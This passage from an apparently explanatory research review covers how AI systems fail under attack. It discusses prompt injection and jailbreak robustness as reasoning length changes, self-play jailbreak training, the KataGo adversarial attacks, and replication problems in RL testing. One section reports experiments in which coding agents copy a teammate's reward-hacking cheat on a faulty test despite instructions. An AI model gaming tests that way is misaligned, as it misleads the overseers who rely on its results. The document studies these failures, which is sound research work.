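A later test extended the result to other developers' models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) set limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens on the reasoning of 12 open models, including ones from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Phi families. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of injected instructions with the longest reasoning, up from 35% with the shortest. It also kept a secret in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's models. The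 attacks came from fixed collections, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker adapts to a model that thinks for longer.

The benefit can reverse if an attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a small chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, the share of injection tests in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of unsafe content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose.

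How much this matters depends on the attack. A password leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but reasoning that only repeats an injected instruction does no damage unless the model acts on that instruction. Wu, Xiang and colleagues point out that models increasingly call tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step could lead to an action even when outsiders can't read it.

The benefit of thinking time also seems to depend on the model's training. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), thinking time adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. KataGo's network limited its search in a similar way. Thinking would then supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

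### Training the attacker and defender together

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one language model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. Half the original requests are harmless, and the attacker is also rewarded if the defender refuses one of these, so refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender.

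They prove that in an idealised version of this game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The argument assumes that a plain refusal earns the defender zero and an unsafe answer earns less. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt gave it a negative reward, the attacker would send that prompt every time and make the average negative, so no such prompt can exist.

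Like the guarantee for self-play in games, this guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, which real training may never reach. It also defines safety by the judge's scores, so an attacker could exploit the judge's mistakes.

In the experiments, self-play still worked better than training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. These are the shares of disguised harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B on three benchmarks:

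| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Defender only | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

Training for both versions also included ordinary conversations, to preserve their general ability. The defender-only method soon reached nearly perfect safety scores in training, but it scored lower against unfamiliar attacks.

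Self-play also produced more varied attacks. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks in self-play, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, much as the Go adversaries settled on one exploit. The extra attacks increased training time by less than half, whereas finding attacks took most of the compute in the Go rounds. A likely reason is that a language model can already write plausible attacks before self-play begins, while the first Go adversary started from random weights.

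Self-play training only partly protected models against adaptive attacks. Across three sizes of Qwen model, an attack that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded 76% to 88% of the time before the training and 62% to 80% afterwards. The improvement may have been small because each training game lasted only one exchange. The success rate of attacks that refine a single prompt fell proportionally more, from 21.8% to 10.8% on the largest model. The main results for these adaptive attacks compare the self-play models only with the original models, so they don't show whether self-play still works better than defender-only training against such attacks.

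### Transfer between developers' models

In 2023, researchers altered images to fool Google's Bard. Zaremba and colleagues report that the same images fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time, which is the most direct example of an attack transferring between different developers' models. A later OpenAI model classified the images more accurately with more time to reason, but the test used images that had not been adapted to that model, so its improvement may partly reflect an outdated attack.

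For text, Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested 12 open models against the same collections of attacks, and none was immune. This shows a common weakness, but it is a less demanding test than transfer, in which attacks fitted to one model are tried on another. Models from different developers can also share a failure when no attacker is involved.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. Agents were told not to write code specially for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty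 test.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example accounts for only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated without seeing any cheat. In another experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. When Vaid removed the sentence but left the accepted cheat in view, 68 of 84 agents (81%) still copied it. The sentence and the example therefore both raise cheating, but the example seems to matter more.

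Vaid suggests two possible reasons for the copying, which are that an accepted cheat signals that the team tolerates cheating and that it shows the agent a method that works. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why many agents copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

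In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from a single planted cheater. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

This kind of social influence differs from an optimised attack because nobody searched for the record most likely to make an agent cheat, and the cheating teammate gained nothing from being copied. The copying agent also passed the visible tests, whereas the victims in Go and simulated football lost by their own measure of success. A high rate of copying shows that even an unoptimised input can cause failure, but a low rate is only weak evidence of what a trained attacker could do.

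Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing accepted cheats made the other five frontier models, all from OpenAI, more likely to cheat, and had the same effect on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. This doesn't establish a general difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Vaid cites another study from 2026, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

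### Reinforcement learning or pretraining?

Copying could come from either stage of training. Pretraining on human text teaches models to continue patterns, including methods that others have used. Reinforcement learning on programming problems rewards code that passes tests, which could make a model more likely to pass them by any available means. Vaid's agents all ran on finished models with fixed weights, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two stages.

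The thinking-time experiments have a similar limit, because Zaremba and colleagues changed how long a model reasoned but never compared it with a version trained without reinforcement learning. Some of the open models, such as R1-Qwen-14B, learned to reason by imitating the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning can therefore help a model that didn't learn to reason directly from rewards.

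More pretraining doesn't reliably make models robust. Zaremba and colleagues cite two studies on this. In one, larger models were only modestly and inconsistently more robust without special training. In the other, models with more pretraining compute were easier to jailbreak.

The self-play experiments give the clearest evidence about reinforcement learning because they measure the same model before and after this training. In one model, a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed, self-play reduced the success rate of disguised requests from WildJailbreak from 99% to 24%. Reinforcement learning can therefore add resistance to attacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also creates weaknesses. To find out, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating good answers, and then tailor new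 attacks to each copy.

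## How do researchers report, check and reuse failure findings?

Outsiders confirmed the Go attacks because the team released its code and games. Many other findings about agent failures are harder to check, and two replication studies of testing tools overturned the main result they set out to repeat. A later Go program can also repeat a mistake that KataGo's developer had already fixed.

### How the Go attacks became public knowledge

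KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody before them had exploited either of its two weaknesses.

Their project grew out of a board position that one of them built by hand. Black wins from this position by simply connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The position would never arise in a real game, but the result suggested that KataGo had weaknesses to find.

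Exploiting the passing weakness hardly required a trained adversary. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed random legal stones around the edge of the board. The newest network lost 45% of its games as Black to the same script. With four search visits per move, both networks were much harder to beat this way. Nobody noticed the weakness, probably because people normally use KataGo with search and try to play well against it.

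The first version of the paper contained only the passing attack. In an online discussion titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, then added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. The discussion also included a proposal to give KataGo a clean-up phase for dead stones. Wang replied that the team was working on attacks that didn't rely on technicalities of the rules. The paper's second version added the cyclic attack and new tests of the passing attack under settings closer to real matches.

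The team released its code with instructions, put many game records on its website, and sent records to David Wu, KataGo's developer. Wu picked positions from these records to train KataGo and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties. Without these, a network might learn that every ring is in danger.

Wu confirmed both weaknesses, and others in the computer Go community confirmed the cyclic one. The team's adversary also beat other people's KataGo bots on a public server, although novices beat the adversary. *Vision transformer* lists Golaxy among the programs that have lost to cyclic attacks. Wang and colleagues give no win rates for most of these outside confirmations, so the confirmations show that each program has the weakness but not how easy it is to exploit.

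### What happened to earlier failures of Go programs

Wang and colleagues also compiled a list of known weaknesses in Go programs, largely from conversations with Wu. The table adds the passing weakness and the results of later experiments.

| Failure | Remedy in KataGo | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading ladders | Added input from a hand-coded ladder reader | Common to many, even with thousands of visits |
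| Missing an immediate capture, usually of a very large group | Added input that counts liberties | Happens occasionally |
| Misplaying the flying dagger opening | Extra training positions | Others still misplay some variations, and a later transformer did too |
| Passing too early | Hand-coded limit on passing, added by the attackers | An older KataGo network also had it |
| Misjudging rings | Extra training positions, with partial success | Found in at least five others, and in a later transformer |
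| Facing an opponent who mirrors every move | None | Costs an occasional game |

Whether a later program repeats a failure seems to depend on whether the repair was made in the code or in the training data. Any program that reuses the code also gets its repairs, but a repair in the training data is lost when someone trains a new network from scratch. For example, the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained kept KataGo's inputs, including the help for ladders and liberties, but not the extra opening positions, and it misplayed the flying dagger.

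Repairs in code also have limits. A routine for ladders is easy to write because each side has only one sensible move at every step. Nobody has written one for rings, and developers can't write one for a weakness nobody has found. The limit on passing works, but it makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents.

### What makes a failure report reusable

Another team can only build on a reported failure if it knows what the attacker was allowed to do. Wang and colleagues specify that the attacker had gray-box access to a frozen KataGo, and they name the network and the number of search visits on each side. They also report how much compute they used to train the attacker, because someone who used more than KataGo's developers could beat it simply by training a better player.

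Without seemingly minor details about how training went, a reader might take an attack's reported win rate for the most it could achieve. The adversary that Wang and colleagues retrained against the May 2023 KataGo network won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. They disclose that two crashes had set the training back, that a conference deadline ended it, and that the win rate was still rising. By their rough estimate, 10,000 GPU-days would have taken it above 90%.

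The project's page *Early adversarial training* shows games against that network, states that the team chose them to display the adversary's wins, and gives the full counts beside them. The team kept the page online after newer results replaced it.

Old adversaries are worth keeping as well as old games. After retraining, the same adversary's win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%. A developer who tested a new network only against the latest adversary could miss a weakness that an earlier version would expose.

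How many training runs a report needs depends on its claim. One successful adversary proves that an exploit exists. To show that one defence is better than another, researchers have to train each of them several times, because results vary with the random seed that sets the starting weights and the chance events of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates how many runs each side of a comparison needs. Its figures fit the rule

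runs per method ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to be detected. With a σ of 5 percentage points, a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

Few studies come close to that. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that three runs per method were too few to rank the methods. On two tasks the uncertainty was wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them. Andam and colleagues also used three training seeds per defence when they compared defences. That is enough to detect a defence whose score falls from thousands of points to almost nothing, but not to rank defences with similar scores.

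Averages can also hide failed agents. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed, but the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't extend down to the failed runs' scores. The standard error is worse because it shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the same proportion fail. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

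*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier examples of this problem. In work from 2018, changing only the random seed produced learning curves that didn't overlap. In work from 2021, several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once the statistics accounted for uncertainty.

### When another team repeats the experiment

MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) searches for starting situations in which an agent fails. It makes small random changes to situations it has already tried, and keeps a changed one for further use if the agent earned less reward in it or went through unfamiliar states. Measuring unfamiliarity takes a statistical model and a lot of computation. Pang and colleagues reported that the tool found more failures with this measure than without it.

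Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious faults in the released MDPFuzz code. In one of the four test tasks, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the agent acted, and later tests began where an earlier one had ended. In another task, about a fifth of the random changes had no effect. Several settings also differed from those in the original MDPFuzz paper.

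The comparison was also hard to repeat. Code for the simpler version existed for only one task, and that code still calculated unfamiliarity before ignoring the result. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that this wasted calculation put the simpler version at a disadvantage, because the original study gave each method a fixed number of hours.

With the faults corrected, the simpler version found more failures in three of the four tasks. The team then rewrote both versions from scratch, added three tasks, and gave every method 5,000 tests. The simpler version found at least as many failures in all seven tasks, including 33% more in a driving simulator. Trying other settings for the statistical model didn't reverse this result.

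Part of the original claim held up, because both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was a spacecraft-landing agent that failed from only about 0.5% of starting situations. This exception matters because testers most need something better than random testing when failures are rare. The failures were also clustered, which should have helped a guided search find them.

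In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study, which had found that a tester trained by reinforcement learning, combined with a search method, was better than random testing at exposing failures in a self-driving system. When they corrected a flaw in how the original study had measured collisions, the advantage disappeared.

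The two replications are a good reason to include random testing and a stripped-down version of the tool in every evaluation, which the MDPFuzz study had done only in part. They are too few to show how often such results fail. By the time of the replication, other researchers were already building on MDPFuzz or comparing their own methods against it.

### What shared libraries standardise

Code for defences against altered inputs has similar faults. Besides the error in the SA penalty's code that later projects inherited, Andam and colleagues found that RADIAL's published code trains with a different loss from the one in its paper, and that WocaR's code omits a component described in its paper.

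The advrl library keeps each defence and attack in its own file. It saves each trained agent with its settings, the exact command that started the training, and the statistics used to rescale the agent's observations. Without those statistics, a reloaded agent would receive wrongly scaled inputs. The library also records the seeds and the reward from each episode for every attack.

A common library doesn't make new scores comparable with old ones, though. advrl implements RADIAL from its paper rather than its code, so its version differs slightly from the defence that produced the original results. A popular library could also spread a new mistake, as the old code did. Andam and colleagues found the mistake inherited from that code while writing their own implementation, which is a reason to maintain some independent versions.

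RoAd-RL, from Mohan and colleagues, standardises how policies, attacks, defences and measurements connect, so users can swap one without rewriting the others. It calculates each episode's seed from a fixed formula, which lets another team rerun the same episode.

The standard interface doesn't give the attack access to the filter, so testing a filter against an adaptive attack takes extra work. Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks, adversarial training, certificates and games with several agents for later versions.

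advrl is also limited to altered inputs, and its developers have concentrated on continuous control tasks such as simulated walking. Neither library would therefore have helped anyone find the cyclic attack. Nor does either paper describe a shared collection of failures from different teams' agents, which is what a developer would need to check a new agent for old mistakes.

### Should researchers publish working attacks?

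Wang and colleagues argue that learned attacks can uncover flaws that have gone unnoticed through years of public use, and they released theirs in a form others could run. They also describe the main danger, that someone could develop an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one, as players did with FineArt.

The game records helped both sides. Wu used them to train KataGo, and players used them to learn the attack.

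Developers who are still training their programs benefit most when researchers publish failures. KataGo's developer could add the new positions to a training run already under way. Leela Zero's final network dates from February 2021, so publication exposed its weakness but did not lead to a fix.

OpenAI searches privately for attacks on its browser agent and hasn't published their success rates, so outsiders can't check how well the retrained agent resists them.

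A middle course, common in computer security, is to tell the developer first and publish once there is a fix. This would have worked poorly for the Go attack, because at least six programs had the weakness and telling one developer would have left the others uninformed. A fix was also slow to come. KataGo's May 2024 network came about 17 months after training on ring positions began, and Tseng and colleagues could still beat it with a retrained adversary.

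Publishing an attack on a Go agent is easy to justify because the worst outcome is a lost game. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. For such systems, researchers could publish the threat model, the resources the attack required and its success rate, and give the failure cases only to developers whose systems might share the flaw. But outsiders were able to confirm the Go failures because anyone could study the games and try the attack, and a restricted release would prevent most of that checking.
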